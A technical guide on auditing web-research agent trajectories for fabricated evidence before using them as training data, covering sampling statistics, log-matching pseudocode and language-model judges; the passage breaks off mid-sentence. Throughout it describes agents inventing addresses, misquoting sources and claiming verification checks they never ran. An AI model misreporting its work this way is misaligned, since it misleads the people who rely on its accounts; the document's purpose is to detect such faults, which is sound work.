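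Zhan and colleagues tested six deep research systems, including products from Google and OpenAI. Of the agents studied, these are the most like a modern teacher model. Depending on the system, 9.8 to 15.1 percent of claims had no support anywhere in the recorded trajectory. Another 7.5 to 21.4 percent were attributed to a document that did not support them.

However, Zhan and colleagues chose the 100 questions to provoke faults. Seventy-five had produced the worst scores in trial runs with two other agents, and the other 25 have no answer. The commercial products' trajectories are also reconstructed from what the web interface displays, so if a product doesn't show every page it read, some claims will look fabricated when they aren't.

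### Why the figures cannot be averaged

| Source | Agent and task | Counted over | Rate | Which answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* | small search agent, Wikipedia questions | trajectories | 11.3–31.0% | correct only |
| Son and colleagues | eight models without tools, research mathematics | traces | 54.0% | all |
| Son and colleagues | the same | mentions of a source | 17.6% | all |
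| Yen and colleagues | o3 in four frameworks, hard browsing questions | claims, averaged over trajectories | 19.0–96.2% | wrong only |
| Sakib and colleagues | eight models, decisions on web cases | trajectories | 12.6% | all |
| Zhan and colleagues | six deep research systems, fault-prone questions | claims | 9.8–15.1% | all |

Averaging these numbers would mix shares of different things. In the mathematics study, for example, the same 720 traces give a rate of 17.6 percent when counted by mention and 54.0 percent when counted by trace.

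Nor is there a reliable way to convert one unit into the other. If a trajectory contains $n$ claims and each has the same independent chance $e$ of being faulty, the chance of at least one fault is

$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

The mathematics traces contain 27.6 mentions on average. With $e = 0.176$, the formula predicts a fake in more than 99 percent of traces. Applying it to each model separately, with that model's own averages, lowers the prediction to 79 percent, still far above the actual 54.0 percent. The fakes are clustered, and traces with any fakes contain nine on average. A developer who reads that 10 percent of claims are unsupported therefore can't tell whether most trajectories have a fault or only a minority.

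The studies' definitions differ even where they count the same unit. Jeon, Yoo and Lee count a correct fact recalled from memory as an error, but the same fact can pass the script used by Sakib and colleagues. The choice of trajectories matters at least as much, because none of these studies starts with a strong web-browsing teacher and keeps only the trajectories that end in a correct answer.

No single number in this table is a defensible base rate for a new training set. But all of the studies found fault rates well above one percent, so it would be unwise to assume a rate near zero. A developer has to read some of the set's trajectories to get a usable figure.

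### Reading a random sample

The sample should come from the accepted trajectories after every other filter has run, since those are the ones the student model will train on. It should be drawn with a random-number generator, because people who pick examples by browsing a dataset tend to choose short or strange ones.

The reader works backwards from the teacher's text to the tool log and asks five questions.

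| Item in the teacher's text | Question | Fault if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Cited address | Did the question or a tool supply this address? | invented address, or an unopened source if the page exists |
| Cited page | Did a tool return the text that the teacher relies on? | unopened source |
| Quotation | Do these words occur in the text returned from that source? | misquotation |
| Claimed check | Does the log contain a call that could have performed it? | unperformed check |
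| Final answer and the facts behind it | Does text returned before this point state or imply it? | unsupported claim |

Because the evidence must appear "before this point", a date that the teacher states at step 4 but finds only at step 9 counts as unsupported at step 4. Jeon, Yoo and Lee apply the same rule when they audit finished trajectories. A guess that the teacher marks as a guess is not a fault, and a good search often starts with one.

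For each fault, the reader records the step and whether it is in the reasoning or the final answer. It also helps to count the citations, quotations and claimed checks that were fine, so that the reading gives a rate per citation as well as per trajectory. In the bridge record, the reader would mark all five faults, but the record would count as one faulty trajectory. A "can't tell" option is useful when, for example, the log stores only part of a page.

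The readers first have to settle some rules, such as which background facts need no source. They can do this on a few trajectories outside the sample and then keep the rules fixed. Zhan and colleagues similarly used 20 trajectories outside their benchmark to refine their automatic evaluator.

Readers should not see the verdict of any automatic check before they give their own. Jeon, Yoo and Lee let a language model's labels guide the people who sorted their trajectories. This saves time, but a reader who sees "no error" may look less carefully. A developer also couldn't fairly use the sample later to test the check, because the check would have influenced the labels.

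### Two readers

Two people should read the same trajectories independently, then compare notes and settle their differences. Simple percentage agreement makes them look better than they are when faults are rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of trajectories on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reports a fault.

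Suppose two readers each flag 20 of 200 trajectories, including 15 that both flag. They agree on 190 trajectories, or 95 percent. Chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so $\kappa$ is 0.72. The two annotators in the study by Zhan and colleagues reached a $\kappa$ of 0.83 before discussion.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty trajectories both readers missed. The second reader flagged 15 of the first reader's 20, or 75 percent. If all the flagged trajectories are faulty and the second reader catches 75 percent of faulty trajectories in general, the 20 that reader flagged imply a total of about 27. Together the readers found 25, so the sample probably contains about two more. The true number may be higher, because a fault that is hard to spot is likely to escape both readers.

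Having two people read the whole sample is a lot of work. Zhan and colleagues had 20 trajectories annotated, which contained about 8,800 separate claims, actions and parts of questions, or about 440 per trajectory. The five questions above need far fewer judgments, because the reader can skip most of the routine reasoning. If that is still too much work, the second reader can read a random part of the sample. Sakib and colleagues did this when they validated their score for reasoning. Two people marked 20 of the 100 cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.87.

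### Dividing the sample by length and subject

Long trajectories give the teacher more chances to make something up. Search-R1 had the fewest error-free trajectories on the dataset where it took the most steps, although those questions were also harder. The subject of the questions also matters. In the mathematics study, words such as "paper" and "journal" appeared in 66.9 percent of traces on research problems but only 10.0 percent on AIME, a competition for school students.

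A simple random sample may contain too few long trajectories, or too few from a small subject, to say anything about them. The remedy is to divide the accepted set into groups (strata) and draw a random sample from each. The overall rate is then a weighted average,

$$\hat f' = \sum_h W_h \hat f_h$$

where $W_h$ is the share of the accepted set that belongs to group $h$, and $\hat f_h$ is the faulty share among the trajectories read from that group.

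Suppose 70 percent of the accepted trajectories are short and 30 percent are long, and the readers take 100 of each. They find 4 faulty short trajectories and 18 faulty long ones. The estimated fault rate for the whole set is $0.7 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 18 = 8.2$ percent. Dividing the 22 faulty trajectories by the 200 read would give 11 percent, which is too high because long trajectories make up half the sample but only 30 percent of the set.

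It could also be useful to divide the set by the number of successful attempts at each question. If the teacher almost always gets a question right, it may be able to answer without browsing, and those trajectories are worth checking separately.

### How much a sample can tell

For a simple random sample with $k$ faulty trajectories out of $n$, the Wilson interval gives a good range for the true share:

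$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, about 95 percent of such intervals contain the true value.

| Faulty trajectories found | Share in the sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 20 of 200 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
| 60 of 200 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| 80 of 800 | 10% | 8.1% to 12.3% |

A sample of 200 trajectories is enough to tell a set with 10 percent faulty trajectories from one with 30 percent, which may be all the precision a developer needs to choose a remedy. Halving the width of the confidence interval requires reading about four times as many trajectories. The size of the training set has little effect on precision as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 200 trajectories give about as precise an estimate for a set of 5,000 as for one of 55,000.

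A sample of 100 trajectories may contain no faults even when the full set contains many. If the true share of faulty trajectories is $f'$, the chance of drawing 100 sound ones in a row is $(1 - f')^{100}$, which is still 5 percent when $f'$ is about 3 percent. In a set of 55,000, that share would be about 1,600 faulty trajectories. To rule out a share above 1 percent with the same confidence, the readers would have to check 299 trajectories without finding a fault.

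These intervals account only for sampling error, not for faults the readers missed or borderline cases that another pair of readers would have decided differently.

Developers can later use the same sample to test automatic checks, but the number of faulty trajectories in it limits how precisely they can measure a check's recall. If a sample of 200 contains 20 faulty trajectories and a check flags 16 of them, its recall is 80 percent, with an interval from 58 to 92 percent. A developer who wants a more precise estimate needs more faulty trajectories, and will find them faster in the groups where the first reading showed they are common.

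## Checking addresses, quotations and claimed actions against the tool log

Four of the five faults involve an address, a quoted passage or a tool call, each of which a program can check against the tool log. This log check takes very little compute, so a developer can apply it to every accepted trajectory instead of a sample.

### An index of what the tools returned

The program first goes through the executed calls in order. It notes every address and passage that came back, with the step number.

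```
seen  = empty table      # address -> list of (step, status)
texts = empty list       # (step, address, passage)

for each address in the question:
    add (0, GIVEN) to seen(normalise(address))

for each executed call, in order, at step t:
    if the result is an error message: skip this call
    for each address in the result:
        add (t, LISTED) to seen(normalise(address))
    if the call opened a page:
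        add (t, OPENED) for the requested address
        add (t, OPENED) for the address the page came from
    add each passage to texts, with t and its own address
```

The program must collect addresses from tool results, not from the teacher's calls, because a teacher can invent an address and then try to open it. If the program collected addresses from calls, the failed attempt would make the invented address look like one a tool had supplied. The program also skips error messages, because they often repeat the requested address.

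Search output needs to be split by result, so that each excerpt stays with the result it came from. Otherwise, an excerpt from one site could seem to confirm a quotation that the teacher attributes to another.

The three tools that Li and colleagues gave their teacher suit this index well, because "search" produces listed addresses and "open" produces opened ones. "Find" works on whichever page is open, so the program has to carry that page's address forward. If a single tool both searches and returns full pages, every result whose text it returned counts as opened.

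### Placing each cited address

The same page can have several addresses, so the program puts them all into one form before comparing them.

| Part of the address | Treatment |
|---|---|
| "http" or "https", "www." | ignore |
| capital letters | ignore in the site name, keep in the path |
| slash at the end, encoded characters | convert to one form |
| anything after "#" | drop, unless the site uses it to select a page |
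| tracking parameters, such as "utm_source" | drop |
| other parameters, such as an article number | keep |

Sakib and colleagues use a looser method. They drop the slash at the end, the part after "#" and all parameters, then count two addresses as the same page if any of five rules holds:

- The addresses are identical.
- One address is the beginning of the other.
- The last two parts of the path are identical.
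- The last part is identical and the address contains "order" or "customer" (for the shopping tasks only).
- The address fits a template in which a placeholder stands for an identifier.

They designed these rules to credit agents for visiting the pages a case required, and the rules are too loose for checking citations. Under the second rule, a visit to a site's front page counts as a match for every page below it. The third rule can match articles on two different newspaper sites. Dropping all parameters gives every article the same address on a site that identifies articles by "?id=".

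Sakib and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the matching. The ranking of the models stayed the same when they removed one required page at a time, but that tests their choice of pages, and the matching rules could still produce many wrong matches. For citations, it is safer to require identical addresses after normalising, and to add exceptions for particular sites where hand-checking shows a need.

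The program can then place each citation:

```
place(address, t):              # the teacher cites it at step t
    entries = seen(normalise(address))
    earlier = entries with step < t
    if earlier contains OPENED:           return "opened"
    if earlier contains LISTED or GIVEN:  return "listed"
    if entries is not empty:              return "seen later"
    return "never seen"
```

The comparison is strict because the teacher writes its reasoning at step $t$ before the tool returns $o_t$. A check against a list of addresses without step numbers would accept a website that the teacher cites at step 4 but first finds at step 6. This can't happen in the final answer, because every tool call comes before it.

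A "listed" result alone does not establish a fault, because the teacher may be citing the excerpt accurately. If there is a quotation, the program can search the excerpt for it. Otherwise, someone has to judge whether the excerpt supports the claim.

Some teachers cite document numbers instead of addresses. The program then needs a table showing which page each number referred to at each step, especially if the numbering restarts with every search.

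### Testing whether a never-seen address exists

An address that never appears in the tool log is fabricated evidence whether or not the page exists, so a developer who only wants to find faulty trajectories needs no further check. To tell an invented address from the address of a real page that the agent never opened, the program needs information from outside the log.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checks the addresses cited by ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in conversations donated by 613 users. A program requests each address, follows any redirects, and labels the address "valid" if the server reports success. If the server returns code 404 (missing) or 410 (gone), the program applies the Wayback Machine test from Rao and colleagues, labelling the address "dead" if a snapshot exists and "hallucinated" if none does. It labels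 timeouts, blocked requests, server errors and other unclear outcomes "unknown".

Amani and colleagues call the "hallucinated" label a conservative lower bound, and an invented address can escape it in several ways. If the teacher invents the whole domain, there is no server to return a 404, so the request ends in a network failure and the address counts as unknown. Some sites return a success code with a "page not found" message, or redirect bad addresses to the front page, and those addresses count as valid.

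For a training set, the test's largest gap is that it passes any real page, even if the teacher never retrieved it. The ChatGPT figures show how large this gap can be.

| ChatGPT citations | Address in the search results | Address not in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 159,580 | 8,930 |
| Valid | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Unknown | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| Dead | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| "Hallucinated" | 2.0% | 1.0% |

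Nearly nine in ten of the addresses missing from the search results lead to live pages. Some may have come from the user or an earlier turn of the conversation rather than from memory. But a developer who only checked whether each address loads would accept these live addresses without checking where they came from.

The left-hand column shows an error in the other direction. The program labelled 3,190 addresses "hallucinated" even though ChatGPT's search tool had returned them. These make up 97 percent of the ChatGPT addresses with that label. Most are probably real pages that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved a copy, although a search tool can also return a broken address. So the number of labelled addresses is a lower bound on the number invented only if the tester first removes every address that appears in the log.

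Even after that step, a missing snapshot is weak evidence that ChatGPT invented an address. Among the addresses that returned a 404 or 410, the archive had no snapshot for 55 percent of those from the search results and 56 percent of those from elsewhere. If ChatGPT had invented many of the addresses from elsewhere, the second figure should be clearly higher.

If the log check runs first, only the addresses missing from the log need the live test, ideally within days of generating the trajectories. The developer should report the unknown addresses separately instead of counting them as real. When the task runs on a fixed offline collection, as in *OpenResearcher*, the program can also look the address up there. This shows whether the teacher could have opened the page, but a page outside the collection may still exist on the web.

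The format of the log can also hide citations from outside the search results. Amani and colleagues found no such citations from DeepSeek, but its exported conversations attach citations only to search results, so none could have appeared, whatever the model wrote.

### Matching quotations

For each quotation, the program looks first in the text returned from the cited source, and then in the rest of the log.

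```
check_quote(quote, source, t):
    q = clean(quote)
    same  = passages from source with step < t
    other = all other passages with step < t
    if same contains q:                   return "exact"
    if similarity(q, same) >= threshold:  return "near", with the differences
    if other contains q:                  return "wrong source"
    return "not found"
```

Cleaning both the quotation and the returned text removes differences unrelated to wording, such as curly and straight quotation marks, line breaks, hyphens at the ends of lines and leftover page markup. If the teacher has marked omitted words with dots, the program should split the quotation there and look for the pieces in order. Very short quotations need a separate rule, because one or two common words will appear on almost any long page.

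For approximate matching, a simple measure is the share of the quotation's words that survive in the closest passage:

$$s(q) = 1 - \min_{w} \frac{d(q, w)}{|q|}$$

Here $w$ is any stretch of the returned text, possibly empty, $|q|$ is the number of words in the quotation, and $d(q, w)$ is the fewest word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn $w$ into $q$. An exact match has a similarity of 1.

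A quotation can be very similar to its source and still misrepresent it. Replacing "began" with "finished" in the history society's sentence reverses the meaning but changes only one word in ten, so the similarity is 0.9. Leaving "not" out of a quotation of 20 words can also reverse the meaning, and the similarity is still about 0.95.

It is better to use approximate matching to find the right passage and then look at the words that differ, because no similarity threshold can separate harmless slips from serious ones. A program can pass a quotation automatically if the only differences are in spelling or punctuation. A changed number, name, verb or negation should count as a misquotation or go to a human reader.

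"Wrong source" is a useful separate result for quotations that the teacher retrieved but attributed to the wrong page. A developer might repair such a citation by finding the correct page in the log, which isn't possible when the quotation appears nowhere in the log.

The script by Sakib and colleagues extends literal matching to facts outside quotation marks. It picks out numbers that appear near words for an activity, as in "ordered 14 times in 30 days". They give no accuracy figure for the script. One foreseeable weakness is that a plain string search for "14" also matches "2014" or "140". Matching only complete numbers avoids this.

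### Matching claimed checks to calls

The program also has to find statements such as "I verified", "I cross-checked" or "a second source confirms". A word list catches the common phrases, and a language model can find less predictable ones. Plans such as "I should verify the date" or "let me check" don't count, because they don't describe anything the teacher has already done.

Each claimed check then needs a call that could have carried it out.

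| What the teacher writes | What the log must contain before that point |
|---|---|
| "I read the full report" | a successful "open" of the report |
| "I cross-checked this against the county register" | text returned from the register |
| "I verified the date" | a call made after the date first came up, with the date in its result |
| "A second source confirms the date" | the date in text from two different sources |
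| "I searched for other candidates" | a search that fits that description |
| "I double-checked my reasoning" | nothing, because the log can't test this |

```
check_claim(claim, t):
    need = the row of the table that fits the claim
    if need is "nothing": return "untestable"
    calls = successful calls before step t that meet need
    if calls come from enough different sources: return "call exists"
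    return "no such call"
```

A page opened twice counts as one source, and two sites that carry the same press release arguably count as one too. The program can count near-identical texts once.

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, use a language model for this kind of audit. Their framework, Agent GPA (goal, plan and action), has a separate judge for each aspect of an agent's work. They wrote the judges' first instructions by hand, then used a prompt optimiser called GEPA to rewrite them based on traces in which people had marked the errors. The rewritten instructions for two of the judges include an audit of verification claims.

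One of these judges checks whether the agent followed its plan. For each claim such as "after examining the document", it has to find the supporting tool call, check that the output is relevant and supports the claim, and mark the claim as verified or fabricated. It also counts the sources the agent actually used. Under its instructions, a single source does not count as a cross-reference.

The other judge examines tool calls. It accepts an agent's report of what a search excerpt contains, but treats a claim to have confirmed the information without visiting the source as fabrication. It rates skipping a planned check as a moderate fault, and falsely claiming to have done the check as a serious one.

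The instructions also warn about a case that can mislead automatic checks. Some agents act by writing code, and they may put a search task into a string and print it without calling the search tool, which can look very much like a search in the trajectory. A log check avoids this error by counting only executed calls.

The reported accuracy doesn't show how well this audit works. Jia and colleagues ran the judges on Claude Sonnet 4 with the hand-written instructions. They used 59 traces from Hugging Face's Open Deep Research agent, which answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants.

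| Judge | Annotated errors of its kind | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 128 | 96.9% | 87.9% |
| Following the plan | 65 | 89.2% | 52.3% |

These errors include malformed calls, misread results and skipped steps. There is no separate figure for false claims of verification. Jia and colleagues report that recall with the rewritten instructions matched or exceeded recall with the hand-written ones, but another language model did the grading.

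The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if all the counts come from the 281 errors that people had marked in these traces. In that case, a "false positive" would be a real error that another judge was meant to catch, and the figures wouldn't show how often a judge flags a sound statement. A developer needs to know that rate before discarding data.

The tool-call judge also identified the right step for only 40.6 percent of the errors in its category, which seriously limits its use for removing a single sentence instead of the whole trajectory.

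Combining the two methods seems best. A language model can find the claims and describe the action each one implies, and a program can search the log for that action. A person can then check any verdict by looking at one call.

### Running the checks on the bridge record

On the bridge record, the checks return the following results.

| Item in the teacher's text | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check against the Tessing Courier, at step 3 | earlier text from that newspaper | no such call |
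| Address of the Tessing County Archive | place in the log | listed at step 1, never opened |
| Quotation from the archive | match with the archive's title and excerpt | not found, similarity 0 |
| Address of the engineering register | place in the log | never seen |
| The year 1931 | search for the number in the returned text | not found |

The archive address appears in the log, so a program that checks only for the address will miss the fault. To find it, the program must separate listed pages from opened ones and then search the archive's excerpt for the quotation. The quotation shares no words with the archive's title or excerpt and doesn't appear anywhere else in the log.

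A live request for the register's address would give different results depending on how much of the address the teacher had invented. If the site is real and only the page is invented, the server would probably return a 404, the archive would have no snapshot, and the label would be "hallucinated". If the site is invented too, the label would be "unknown".

The choice of comparison text matters most for the last row, which goes beyond addresses and quotations. The script by Sakib and colleagues would accept 1931 because the year matches the reference answer, but a program that searches only the returned text flags it. Accepted trajectories all match the reference answer by definition, so a check on them must exclude that answer from the comparison text.

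### Where the matching goes wrong

Even a small error rate per citation can lead the program to flag many sound trajectories. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of sound citations, and the errors are independent, it will flag 18 percent of sound trajectories with 20 citations. Most of these errors have a few recognisable causes.

**Redirects.** A teacher may open a shortened address and then cite the full address of the page it reached. If the tool records only the requested address, the cited page will look as if it was never opened. Storing both addresses solves this. Redirects can also hide a failed visit. If a site redirects to a login page, the tool reports success and logs an "open", but the text it returns is only a login prompt. Setting a minimum text length and searching for typical login phrases will catch many of these cases.

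**Cut-off pages.** Many tools return only the beginning of a long page. If the teacher quotes a passage beyond that point, the quotation did not come from this visit, and the program is right to flag it. But if the teacher received the whole page and the developer later shortened the log to save space, the flag is a false alarm. The log should record whether the tool or the developer cut the page, and the program should return "can't tell" when the log contains less text than the teacher received.

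Shortening a trajectory for training can remove a page but leave a quotation from it. The student would then learn to write quotations whose source is missing from the example, even though the teacher made no such error. The log check should therefore run on the final training examples as well as the original trajectories. Li and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens so that they didn't have to cut any trajectories.

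When the browsing tool returns summaries, as in *WebDancer*, a quotation can match the log but not the page. If the developer also stores the original page, the program can check the quotation against both the page and the summary. A match with the summary alone points to a fault in the tool rather than the teacher, but the trajectory still contains a false quotation.

**Deleted evidence.** If the system deletes old results to save space, or replaces them with notes, a quotation may match the full log even though the teacher could no longer see its source. The teacher may have copied the quotation from the notes or reconstructed it. The program should keep two versions of the returned text, one with everything retrieved so far and one with only what is still visible at step $t$, and report any quotation that matches only the first. It should never index the teacher's own notes as evidence,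 because a quotation invented in the notes would then pass the check when it appeared in the answer.

A literal search treats "1.2 million" and "1,200,000" as different numbers, and "9 May 1931" and "1931-05-09" as different dates. The program can convert numbers, dates and common units into a standard form before comparing them. It also needs a tolerance for rounding, which should be narrow for years and wider for populations. Calculated numbers are harder to check. If a page lists 14 orders without stating the total, it supports "14 orders" even though that phrase appears nowhere in the text. A number missing from the log should therefore be checked further, whereas a missing address is usually enough to establish a fault.

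**Translated quotations.** A teacher may read a German page and put an English translation in quotation marks. Even a perfect translation will share almost no words with the original. The program can detect that the languages differ and return "can't tell" instead of "not found". It can still compare names, dates and numbers, which usually stay the same in translation. A bilingual reader or a language model has to check the rest.

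Developers can measure the program's remaining errors on the hand-read sample. They should measure addresses, quotations and claimed checks separately, because a program that finds every invented address may still miss half of the claimed checks that never happened. The false alarms are worth reading one by one, since a single site with an unusual address format can cause many of them.

### Opened pages that don't support the claim

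Suppose the teacher had written that the bridge opened in 1931 and cited only the history society's page, which gives no opening date. The answer would still pass all the tests of addresses, quotations and actions. The address is real, a search returned it, and the teacher opened the page before answering. The answer contains no quotation to compare with the page and no claimed check to match with a call.

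A search for the number 1931 would catch this case, but only because the claim contains a number that the log lacks. If the page had mentioned a flood in 1931, the search would find the number, but the claim would still have no support. If the teacher had cited the page to say the bridge was the first steel crossing in the county, the program would have nothing specific to search for. Catching either error requires reading the page and judging whether it supports the claim.

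## Checking claims against the retrieved text

For each statement the teacher makes, a claim check uses a language model to look for support in the text that the tools had already returned. People often disagree about whether a page supports a sentence, but rarely about whether an address appears in the log. A claim check therefore makes more mistakes than a log check, both by missing faults and by flagging sound statements.

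### From the teacher's text to a verdict

Most claim checks follow roughly the same procedure:

```
for each step t, and then for the final answer:
    split the teacher's text into single claims
    set aside plans, stated guesses and agreed background facts
    for each remaining claim:
        find the passages returned before t on the claim's subject
        decide: supported, contradicted, not found or can't tell
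combine the decisions into one verdict on the trajectory
```

The text needs splitting into separate claims because one part of a sentence can be supported when another isn't. In the bridge record, the teacher writes that according to the Tessing County Archive, the bridge opened on 9 May 1931. This contains a claim about the bridge and a claim about what the archive's page says. If the history society's page had given that date, the claim about the bridge would have support, but the claim about the archive would still be false. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, so "it" becomes "the Orrin Ford Bridge".

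Yen and colleagues split only the final explanation into claims, but a training set needs the teacher's reasoning checked against the retrieved text as well.

*EG-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for search agents, removes claims that are redundant, ambiguous or unverifiable, or that need substantial inference beyond the retrieved evidence. This is reasonable for training, where the remaining claims serve as reference facts. A check for faults shouldn't use the same rule, because invented details are often unverifiable and the check would discard claims it is meant to find. It should mark ambiguous claims as "can't tell" and can safely remove only redundant ones.

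A long trajectory may contain far more text than a judge can read carefully for every claim. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose instructions change partway through a task, narrows the search to pages that contain words from the claim's subject. A model then reads only the matching pages, in order, until one provides enough evidence. A word match alone never counts as evidence, and a claim stays unverified if no page sufficiently supports it.

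This saves a lot of reading, but a sound claim can be marked as unsupported if the search misses the passage that supports it. If the history society's page says only "the new crossing", a search for "Orrin Ford Bridge" may miss the relevant paragraph. Searching the log more widely before settling on "not found" would catch some of these cases.

Claims that something doesn't exist need their own rule, because the retrieved text may not state the absence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives one for agents that carry out tasks on websites. Its verifier accepts "no online booking available" if no page the agent saw shows a booking option and it isn't common knowledge that one exists. The verifier rejects a conclusion when the agent didn't look everywhere it needed to. In the paper's example, an agent names the highest-ranked hockey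 team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions.

The simplest rule is to flag a trajectory if any of its claims fails. As with citations, false alarms add up. If the check wrongly fails 1 percent of supported claims, it would flag 63 percent of sound trajectories with 100 claims. Requiring two failed claims lowers this to 26 percent, but then a trajectory with a single invented fact would usually pass. Rechecking the failed claims more carefully is usually better. If the second check clears nine out of ten false alarms, the share of sound trajectories flagged falls to about 10 percent, although it may also clear some real faults.

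### A language model as judge

The most common design uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved text supports a claim, as Du and colleagues do in their filter. The judge can check timing as well as content. *GrepSeek* (Salemi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to discard any trajectory whose reasoning or commands reveal a fact that the agent could not yet have seen.

This rule is necessary because of how the trajectories are made. A "Tutor" model that has the answer works backwards to find a chain of supporting documents. A "Planner" model without the answer then writes the reasoning in forward order, and the Tutor edits it to lead to the right search commands. This editing can introduce facts from the end of the chain into earlier steps. The Tutor also acts as the judge. It has the information needed to check for these facts, but it is reviewing text it helped write, and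 a separate judge would be less likely to repeat the same oversight.

A judge may also rely on prior knowledge to accept a true claim that the retrieved text doesn't support. This is a particular risk with accepted trajectories, because their final answers are all correct. For example, a judge may read a page about a famous bridge's construction and approve the opening date from memory, even though the page never gives it.

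People make this mistake too. One annotator working with Rosset and colleagues reviewed a task about UPS pickup points and at first gave the agent credit for listing services that sounded normal for UPS, although none of the screenshots showed them. The annotator later described this as filling gaps with "likely true" background knowledge. A language model has more such knowledge, so it may well do this more often, but the paper doesn't measure that.

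One remedy is to make the judge quote the passage that supports each claim. A log check can then confirm that the passage exists, and a person can quickly see whether it's relevant. Rosset and colleagues instead score each trajectory twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the screenshots. They found that a judge with the screenshots could use them to fill in support for claims that the agent had made without any basis. Differences between the two scores point to claims that need a closer look.

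A developer can also test how much a judge relies on memory by taking claims that human readers found to be supported, deleting every passage that supports them, and running the judge again. The claims are still true but no longer supported, so the judge should reject all of them. If it accepts 60 out of 200, its recall on true but unsupported claims is 70 percent.

The reverse test changes a fact in both the claim and the page, for example by replacing 1931 with 1937. The judge should still accept the claim, because the page supports it. If it rejects the claim, it is probably using its own knowledge. Both tests reuse existing labels, so they take little extra work.

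### Comparing triples

GraphRail, the method proposed in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, tries to keep the model's own knowledge out of the verdict. A language model only converts the text into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Fixed rules then compare the triples. For the bridge record, they might look like this:

| Text | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
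| Question | Orrin Ford Bridge | opened to traffic in | unknown |
| History society's page | Orrin Ford Bridge | work began in | spring of 1928 |
| Teacher's answer | Orrin Ford Bridge | opened in | 1931 |

The program looks for triples from the pages and from the teacher's text that match the known parts of the question. It shortlists the three most similar candidates and compares their subjects, relations and objects separately. The score of a candidate $c$ for a question triple $q$ is the lowest of these similarities:

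$$A(q, c) = \min_{f} s_f(q, c)$$

Here $f$ runs over the known parts of the question triple, and $s_f$ is the similarity for part $f$. A candidate matches if its score is at least 0.60. Taking the minimum prevents the identical bridge name from hiding the difference between "opened" and "work began".

Suppose "opened to traffic in" has a similarity of 0.9 to "opened in" and 0.5 to "work began in". Then only the teacher's triple matches. Since the teacher gives a value for the unknown and no page does, GraphRail labels this part of the question "unsupported". If the similarity to "work began in" were 0.65, both triples would match and the label would be "conflict", because 1931 and 1928 differ.

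GraphRail also has a "missing" label for parts of the question that neither the pages nor the teacher's reasoning cover. It flags the whole trajectory if any step contains an unsupported or conflicting claim, or if any part of the question is still missing at the end. It checks other concrete claims in the reasoning with a similar comparison, limited to evidence from earlier steps.

These rules are easy to trace, but they can fail on simple cases. If the page described the bridge as opening three years after work began, no page triple would contain 1931, so GraphRail would probably flag a fair inference. A page with the words "the first cars crossed in 1931" might also fall below the threshold, because its wording differs from the question's.

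GraphRail can also miss citation errors. It pools the triples from all retrieved pages, so a claim attributed to the wrong page can pass if another page supports it.

### Testing whether the tool outputs help

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVisTool*, test whether the tool outputs make the answer easier to find. Their teacher model, Qwen3.5-Plus, uses tools that crop or enhance images for visual tasks such as reading charts and finding small objects in photographs. They argue that a strong teacher can often answer without these tools and may call them only because it is instructed to. A judge could still approve such a trajectory because the tool outputs agree with the answer.

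The test uses a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a probe. The probe first tries each question four times with only the original image. It then tries four more times with the teacher's tool calls and their outputs added, but without the teacher's reasoning or final answer. Xiang and colleagues keep the trajectory if the teacher's answer is correct and

$$\bar p_{\text{tool}} - \bar p_0 \ge 0.25$$

where $\bar p_{\text{tool}}$ and $\bar p_0$ are the probe's success rates with and without the tool outputs. With four attempts each, this means at least one additional correct answer. They had already removed questions that the probe answered correctly more than twice without tools.

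Four attempts are too few to judge one trajectory reliably. If the tool outputs are useless and the probe has a 25 percent chance of success with or without them, a trajectory that passes the first screening still has about a 36 percent chance of passing overall by luck. If the probe's chance of success is 50 percent, a useless trajectory passes about half the time. More attempts or a higher threshold would reduce these errors.

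Even so, the filter seems to have helped. Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on different versions of the data with the same training budget. The model trained on records with both a correct answer and useful tool outputs scored 1.7 points higher on their benchmark than the model trained on records filtered only for correct answers, and 3.4 points higher than the model trained on records filtered only for useful outputs. They measured task performance, so the result doesn't show whether the trained models made fewer unsupported claims.

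If applied to web browsing, the test would probably reject the bridge record, because nothing in the retrieved text would lead the probe to answer 1931. But it could pass the record if any page had given that year, as could a judge that checks only the answer against the evidence. The test is useful for finding answers that don't depend on the research, but it can't replace a check of individual claims.

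A web version would also have to hide guesses in the teacher's search queries. If the teacher searches for "Orrin Ford Bridge opened 1931", the probe can copy the answer from the query. Salemi and colleagues avoid a similar leak by forbidding the Tutor to use the current target answer or its aliases as search terms. For the probe, a developer could mask the reference answer in the queries but leave it in the returned text.

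Long web pages are another difficulty. Xiang and colleagues cut each tool call and each response to 10,000 characters before showing them to the probe. On a long page, this could remove the one sentence that supports the answer.

### How well GraphRail finds faulty trajectories

Jeon, Yoo and Lee compared GraphRail with three models that judge the text directly. On HotpotQA, they used 500 trajectories from the search agent Search-R1, including those with wrong answers. Human annotators marked 274 of them as faulty, so a check that flagged every trajectory would have 54.8 percent precision and 100 percent recall.

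The paper reports precision $P$ and recall $R$ but not the false-positive rate $p$. With a base rate $b$, it follows from

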